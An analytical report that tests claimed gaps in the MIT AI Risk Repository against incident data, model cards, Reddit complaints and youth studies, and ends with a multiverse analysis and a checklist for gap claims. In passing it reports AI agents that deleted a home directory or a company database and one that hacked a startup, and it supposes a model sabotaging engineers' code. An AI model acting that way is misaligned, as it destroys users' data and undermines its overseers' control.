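| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 2.4% | 4.6% | 14.7% |
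| False or misleading information | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.4% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 1.2% | 5.9% | 6.8% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 0.3% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 1.0% | 7.5% | 0.3% |
| Power centralization | 0.1% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Environmental harm | 0.1% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Governance failure | 0.2% | 2.8% | 0% |

The repository's shortfall in malicious use comes almost entirely from fraud, such as the use of deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Disinformation has about the same share in the repository as among incidents, and cyberattacks and weapons have a much larger share in the repository.

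Even for fraud, "overlook" is too strong, because 37% of frameworks in the current repository mention fraud, slightly above the average for a subdomain. A harm's share of incidents measures how often journalists report it, and a list of different risks need not repeat an item in proportion to its frequency.

System safety makes up almost equal shares of the repository (23.3%) and the incidents (23.9%), but the contents differ. Nearly all the incidents are ordinary failures, such as a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers. The repository, however, has slightly more entries on AI pursuing its own goals than on lack of capability or robustness.

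This comparison cannot test the two main gaps, multi-agent risks and AI welfare. The scheme Rao and colleagues used had no category for multi-agent risks; the MIT team added one later. Their published totals leave no model-card mentions or incidents for AI welfare, but the researchers discuss system safety as if it had only three subdomains, none of which is AI welfare, so GPT-4o may not have had that option. Their instructions to the model also define an AI incident as harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, which would exclude a wrong done to an AI system.

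### What users complain about

Another test is to build the categories from users' complaints. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) did this in *Move Fast and Mend Things* with Reddit posts, excluding comments. They collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 communities between January 2025 and June 2026. A small Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, selected about 575,000 that seemed to describe harm or worry caused by AI.

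The researchers checked this filter on 50 accepted and 50 rejected posts. Their results imply that 15 of the accepted posts were not about AI harm and one of the rejected posts was. They report that the filter caught 97% of relevant posts, but that figure applies only to a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts. In the full collection, rejected posts outnumber accepted ones by about nine to one. If one in 50 rejected posts was relevant, as in the sample, the filter missed about 100,000 relevant posts and caught roughly 80%. A single missed post is too little evidence for a firm estimate, but the true figure could easily be well below 97%.

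The model then reduced each post to short concepts, such as "API token leaks", and merged similar ones until about 43,000 remained. It organized the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, without being given any existing taxonomy. A subject that few people raise is therefore unlikely to get a category. The MIT team, by contrast, created a category for AI welfare from what it called a minor theme. A neglected subject can therefore appear in the MIT scheme with a low score, but is more likely to be missing from the Reddit taxonomy.

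Two researchers compared the result with each of the 24 subdomains in the MIT scheme. They agreed on 21 and settled the other three by discussion.

| Match in the Reddit taxonomy | MIT subdomains |
|---|---|
| Covered (13) | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups; privacy; security vulnerabilities; false or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem; disinformation, surveillance and influence; fraud; overreliance; inequality and job quality; devaluation of human effort; lack of capability or robustness |
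| Partly covered (8) | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; loss of human agency; competitive dynamics; governance failure; AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of transparency; multi-agent risks |
| Not covered (3) | Power centralization; environmental harm; AI welfare and rights |

Two of the four gaps that Slattery and colleagues reported are covered here. Pollution of the information ecosystem matches a subcategory for "slop", the mass-produced AI content that fills search results and websites. Unequal performance matches complaints about hiring software and algorithms that set delivery drivers' pay, although these complaints are more about unfair treatment than about systems that work less well for some groups.

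Some of the partial matches are loose. Rowe and colleagues match competitive dynamics, which concerns races between AI developers or states, with exaggerated marketing. They match multi-agent risks with a category about AI agents that take unwanted actions, such as one that deleted a user's home directory, but the category's definition does not mention interaction between agents. A stricter reader could mark both subdomains as missing, which would bring multi-agent risks closer to their position in the frameworks and in AGORA.

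### Harms with no category

Rowe and colleagues also name four harms that they say the MIT scheme lacks:

- unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms
- use of people's data to train models without their consent
- the burden on employees when managers adopt AI too early
- grief when a company withdraws an AI companion

Their own comparison table partly contradicts this. It matches the first harm with unequal performance and inequality, and the second with devaluation of human effort. The third overlaps with the marketing category that they matched with competitive dynamics. The MIT scheme has no separate categories for these harms, but a coder could still place them in existing ones.

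The same table can also be used to look for user-reported harms that the MIT taxonomy lacks. It links 40 of the 47 Reddit subcategories to at least one MIT subdomain, either directly or through a broader category. Four of the other seven describe general user frustration, such as annoyance at subscription fees. The last three are predatory lending, anxiety about AI, and grief over AI companions. Predatory lending could probably go under fraud and manipulation, so the two psychological harms are the strongest candidates for missing categories.

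The evidence for grief is fairly detailed. About 8,500 posts (1.5%) concern it, with peaks in August 2025, when OpenAI first replaced its GPT-4o model, and in February 2026, when it retired the model. One user wrote of a grief that "lives in a little corner of my heart". The timing suggests that people were reacting to particular losses, not just expressing a general worry. But more than half of the posts came from three communities for users of ChatGPT and Character.AI, so they do not show how common the harm is among all users. The nearest subdomain in the MIT scheme is overreliance and unsafe use. Classifying grief there would identify the attachment as the problem and could hide the company's part in ending it.

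A review of research on young people points to other candidates. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, examined 100 studies of people under 18 and AI, 71 of them from a single human-computer interaction conference. They classified risks with YAIR, a scheme of six categories and 84 risks to young people from generative AI. The MIT taxonomy they refer to is Saeri and colleagues' classification of remedies, not the Domain Taxonomy of risks, so their results do not directly test the MIT risk categories.

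Saha and colleagues added three categories of risk that YAIR did not adequately cover: control, agency and power; usability, accessibility and digital exclusion; and system reliability. Judging by their names, the first and third would fit the MIT subdomains for loss of human agency and lack of robustness, while the second would fit only partly. So the general MIT taxonomy includes most of what was missing from YAIR, the specialist one.

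The studies reviewed describe possible harms to children's development. Students who worked with AI "peers" reported weaker social cohesion, and quieter students asked their teachers even fewer questions. Researchers also worried that automated praise would teach children to behave well for the system instead of developing their own values. A coder could classify all these harms as overreliance, but they would then be as hard to find as harm to animals is under environmental harm.

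The MIT classification of remedies also needed additions for young people, including tools that give hints before full answers and explanations suited to a child's age. The review lists no countermeasures under model alignment or environmental impact management, two of the five types that Saeri and colleagues found uncommon. But studies of how children use AI rarely involve training a model or running a data center, so the absence of these remedies from the review is weak evidence of neglect.

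Saha and colleagues recorded whether each claim was a study's own observation, a participant's concern, a consequence that the authors expected, or a statement from earlier literature. Adding this label to a risk repository would let users separate harms that researchers have observed from those that they only predict.

### What each source can't see

Every collection leaves out some harms because of the way people produce the texts. The MIT AI Risk Initiative advises users to distinguish reported incidents from predicted risks. This distinction matters for weapons. Only 8 of the 869 incidents involve cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, but a database of past events would include a pandemic caused by an AI-designed pathogen only after it had begun.

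Incident data can also go out of date quickly. Rowe and colleagues report that posts about security and privacy problems with AI agents rose steeply in early 2026. They cite news reports of an agent that deleted a company's database and another that hacked a startup. The incidents that Rao and colleagues classified came from January 2025, before any of this, so their 0.3% figure for AI pursuing its own goals should not be taken as a current estimate.

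Other harms happen but never reach a database. Journalists prefer events with a date and a victim, and Rao and colleagues point out that slow, systemic harms are harder to trace and less likely to make the news. Users can see that a chatbot invented a court case, but a job applicant cannot tell from one rejection whether the software treats women worse than men. Reddit users are also younger, more often male and American, and better educated than people in general.

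| Subdomain | Frameworks | AGORA documents | Model cards | Incidents | Reddit taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI welfare and rights | 3%, lowest | Lowest | None, but possibly not an option | Outside the definition | Not covered |
| Multi-agent risks | 7%, second-lowest | Second-lowest | No category | No category | Partly covered |
| Power centralization | 41% | Among the five lowest | 0.1% of mentions | 1.3% | Not covered |
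| Environmental harm | 38% | Possibly among the five lowest | 0.1% of mentions | None | Not covered |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 37% | In neither the top nor the bottom five | 2.4% of mentions | 14.7% | Covered |

AI welfare comes last or is absent in every column, but some columns are weaker evidence than others. Model cards and incidents have the problems already noted, and the Reddit study may have been unlikely to register harm to AI systems because the model's options for recording who had suffered a harm ranged from the author of the post to people in general. The AGORA ranking is therefore the main outside evidence for this gap, as it is for multi-agent risks.

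Power centralization and environmental harm show the opposite pattern. Frameworks mention them fairly often, while the other sources mostly do not. These low counts are not independent evidence that the harms are minor. Model cards, incident reports and Reddit posts all describe single cases (one model, one event or one person's experience), but these two harms build up across many cases. Because the same limitation produced each low count, the agreement between these sources is more like agreement within a framework family.

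## Testing one finding from start to finish: the low count of pre-deployment risks

Besides gaps in subject matter, Slattery and colleagues report a gap in timing. Only 13% of the entries in the MIT database concern risks that arise before an AI system is deployed, while 62% concern risks that arise afterwards. The remaining 25% are classed as "other". The team warns that this imbalance could lead people to overlook threats from development itself. This finding is a good test case because the paper and its supplement contain most of the numbers needed to check it.

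### Entries or documents?

The 13% is a share of entries, about 190 of the 1,480 that the coders could classify by cause.

The share of documents with a pre-deployment entry is less certain. According to the supplement, 46 of the 74 documents (59%) have at least one, but 46 of 74 is 62%. The supplement's own table marks 44 documents, and 44 of 74 is 59%, so 46 is probably the mistake. An earlier version of the paper has a similar mismatch, giving 39 of 65 documents as 58% instead of 60%. Leaving out the two documents without usable entries gives 44 of 72, or 61%.

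Most frameworks therefore do mention pre-deployment risks, but the 61% that do is well below the 94% (68 of the 72 documents) that mention post-deployment risks. It is close to the 63% for unfair discrimination, the most widely mentioned of the 24 subdomains, but that comparison is less fair because a phase of a system's life is much broader than a subdomain.

The larger difference is in how many risks each framework lists. Documents that cover pre-deployment risks list about four of them on average, while those that cover post-deployment risks list 13 or 14.

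Some of the 28 documents without a pre-deployment entry had little reason to include one. SafetyBench and both versions of the MLCommons benchmark, for example, test the answers of a finished model.

### What counts as "before deployment"

The MIT team (Slattery and colleagues) adapted its timing categories from Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy, which does not define deployment. The team took deployment to mean that end users, not just developers, are using the product.

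This definition determines how to classify a company's internal use of its own models. Suppose a company's engineers use a new model for months before its release. If the model sabotages their code, or a spy steals the model, the harm occurs before deployment. Use by the company's accountants is harder to classify, because they work for the developer but use the model much as a customer would. Slattery and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple division into phases does not suit systems that developers retrain continuously.

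Some frameworks may not use this definition. If a framework counts internal use as deployment, an entry on the dangers of "deployed" models might be meant to cover risks from internal use. A coder who followed the wording would put that entry under post-deployment, so some of these risks may be in the 62%.

It is also unclear what has to happen before deployment for a risk to count as pre-deployment. In Yampolskiy's taxonomy, timing refers to when an AI system becomes dangerous. In the MIT scheme, it refers to when the risk occurs, but the supplement's example of a pre-deployment risk is a vulnerability caused by coding errors, which developers make before release and attackers may exploit years later. Biased training data raises the same problem, because a hiring system trained on it treats applicants unfairly only after an employer starts using the system.

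The 190 or so entries therefore probably mix mistakes that developers make before release with harms that happen before release. Only the harms are threats from development itself in the narrow sense. Burges Salmon reproduces a breakdown of the April 2025 version that gives some idea of the mixture. It shows pre-deployment entries as a percentage of all entries coded by cause:

| Cause | Intentional | Unintentional | Intent unclear or mixed | Total |
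|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2% | 4% | 1% | 7% |
| AI | 1% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| Other | – | 1% | 1% | 2% |

The largest group is unintentional human actions, such as choosing poor training data. Entries in which an AI system causes the risk before deployment make up 4% of the total. Some of these may also describe later harm, because the supplement's example of an unintentional risk is a system that develops biases from incomplete data.

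If most of the 190 entries concern mistakes that cause harm only later, frameworks cover harm during development even less than the 13% suggests. Someone could check this by reading the entries and recording separately when the cause arises and when the harm occurs.

### The quarter of entries under "other"

Slattery and colleagues use "other" both for entries that give no clear time and for entries that span both phases. The MIT AI Risk Repository's website mentions only the first use, so readers who rely on it may assume that none of these entries concern development.

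Some risks that span both phases clearly arise before deployment. The supplement's example is the electricity, cooling water and rare metals that generative models require. Training a model consumes all three before anyone outside the company can use it, but this entry is not part of the 13% counted as pre-deployment.

The share of entries that touch on the period before deployment is therefore between 13%, if no "other" entry does, and 38%, if all of them do. The post-deployment share is likewise between 62% and 87%. The rule affects the smaller category more, because counting every "other" entry under both phases would nearly triple the pre-deployment share but raise the post-deployment share by only two-fifths.

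The supplement may help narrow the range. It reports that 8% of entries are "other" for entity, intent and timing at once. Entries that vague may not give a time at all, and if none of them spans both phases, the upper limit falls from 38% to 30%. But the sentence about electricity and water mentions neither a person nor an intention, so it could be one of these entries. The range of 13% to 38% is therefore safer.

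Reading a random sample of the entries under "other" for timing would narrow the range much more. There are about 370, and anyone can copy the database and filter for them. If a researcher read 100 and found that half spanned both phases, the share of entries touching on development would be about 26%, plus or minus two percentage points.

The share of documents with a pre-deployment entry also has a range. Of the 28 documents without one, 21 have at least one entry whose timing is "other". If all 21 discuss development in those entries, the share rises from 61% to 90%.

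Coding errors could also affect the result, since only one person coded each entry and the published comparisons with language models tested domains, not timing. If a second coder moved a tenth of the post-deployment entries to pre-deployment, the pre-deployment share would rise from 13% to 19%. Moving a tenth of the pre-deployment entries to post-deployment would lower it only to 12%.

### What the later frameworks changed

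In 2024, when the database had 43 documents, 10% of the 668 entries coded by cause, or about 67, were pre-deployment risks. By 2026, the total was about 190 out of 1,480. So of the 812 entries from documents added since 2024, roughly 125, or 15%, were pre-deployment risks. Because the published figures are rounded, that share could be anywhere from 14% to 17%.

Most of the increase came from unintentional human actions before deployment, which rose from less than 2% of the entries in 2024 to 4% in April 2025. Unintentional AI actions before deployment fell from 3% to 2%. IBM's atlas, which sorts most risks by the stage at which they arise, and the catalog of risk sources by Gipiškis and colleagues are likely sources of the increase. Both are long documents added in April 2025. If so, the overall rise from 10% to 13% may reflect the detail in these two documents more than a change in what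 authors worry about. Counting the entries from each document in the public spreadsheet would show whether these two account for the increase.

The share of documents that include pre-deployment risks also rose, from 22 of the 41 usable original documents (54%) to 22 of the 31 later ones (71%). With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. The later documents also average about 31 entries each, compared with 18 for the original ones, so they had more chances to include at least one pre-deployment risk.

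Removing any single document leaves the document share between 61% and 62%. Merging the five framework families raises it to 43 of 66, or 65%. In three of the families, at least one member mentions pre-deployment risks and at least one does not. For example, the full International AI Safety Report has a pre-deployment entry, but the interim edition does not.

### Trying every reasonable combination

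Each check so far has changed only one choice. A *multiverse analysis* repeats a calculation under every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. Psychologists developed it because researchers often make several defensible decisions while preparing their data but publish the result of only one combination. The analysis shows whether a finding depends on those decisions and which of them matter most.

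For pre-deployment risks, the published figures let us vary only three choices: which documents to include, whether to count entries or documents, and how to handle "other". When counting entries, we can treat "other" as not pre-deployment, remove it from the total, or count all of it as touching on development. Removing it makes no sense for document shares, so each set of documents can be counted in five ways, three for entries and two for documents.

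| Count | Original 41 documents | Later 31 documents | All 72 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries, "other" not counted as pre-deployment | 10% | about 15% | 13% |
| Entries, "other" removed from the total | 13% | about 21% | 17% |
| Entries, all "other" counted | 34% | about 41% | 38% |
| Documents, "other" not counted as pre-deployment | 54% | 71% | 61% |
| Documents, all "other" counted | 85% | 97% | 90% |

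The 15 results range from 10% to 97%. They depend most on whether entries or documents are counted, then on how "other" is treated, and least on which documents are included.

Post-deployment risks have a higher share in all 15 cases. This is true even when every "other" entry counts toward pre-deployment and none toward post-deployment, although the gap in document shares then shrinks to four percentage points (90% for pre-deployment and 94% for post-deployment).

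So these frameworks do list more risks from deployed systems than from systems in development, but the size of the imbalance is much less certain. The ratio of post-deployment to pre-deployment entries is nearly five to one if "other" entries are ignored, but could be as low as about two to one if every "other" entry spans both phases.

At least 61% of the frameworks mention a risk from development, so most do not overlook that period. The 10% and 65% figures measure what authors chose to list, not when risks arise. In 2024, ITPro took them to mean that risks emerged during deployment instead of development, adding that "we didn't know this would happen until it did". Burges Salmon was more careful, noting that the figures reflect how risks were classified and not necessarily where they materialize.

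It remains unclear whether frameworks neglect harms that occur during development, because the coding does not separate those harms from mistakes made before deployment whose effects appear later. The table cannot resolve this, because testing another definition of deployment would require recoding the entries.

A multiverse analysis also depends on someone's judgment about which options are reasonable, and a careless or biased analyst could make a finding look fragile by adding weak options. The results all come from the same data, so 15 results that agree are not 15 independent confirmations. Registering a protocol in advance, as the MIT team did, does not replace a multiverse analysis, because readers still see the result of only one combination of options.

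### A procedure for publishing or judging a gap claim

Researchers who report that a risk is underrepresented can make the claim much easier to check by taking seven steps:

1. **Name the documents and the coding scheme in the claim.** "Few people discuss AI welfare" is too broad. "Two of the 72 usable frameworks in the December 2025 MIT database have an entry under AI welfare and rights" is something a reader can verify. The claim should also define any term that decides borderline cases, as "deployed" does here.
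2. **Report both the document share and the entry share, with the counts behind them.** A reader who saw only the 13% could easily conclude that most frameworks ignore development.
3. **Publish the table of documents by category.** The MIT team's tables make it possible to correct the count of 46, test the effect of framework families and compare older documents with newer ones.
4. **Have two people code rare categories independently, and publish how well they agree.** Large catch-all categories such as "other" need the same check, because they can hide many entries that belong elsewhere.
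5. **Recode the old entries when adding a category.** If that is too much work, report the new category's share only for documents coded since it became available.
6. **Recount without each document and with each framework family merged.** This takes minutes once the table exists.
7. **Show the results under every reasonable combination of choices.** A table as small as the one above is enough if only a few choices are in doubt.

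The MIT team already does most of the first three steps, and its public spreadsheet would let others do much of the rest. Double coding and recoding take the most work, but they don't have to cover the whole database. For pre-deployment risks, reading the 190 entries and a sample of 100 from "other" would answer the main open questions.

A reader without access to the data can still check how many documents the percentage is based on and how entries that were unclear or fit two categories were handled. If the unclear entries outnumber those in the supposedly rare category, as they do here by almost two to one, the published share is best read as a minimum. A claim that one category is rarer than another may still be sound if the first would remain smaller with all the unclear entries added to it.
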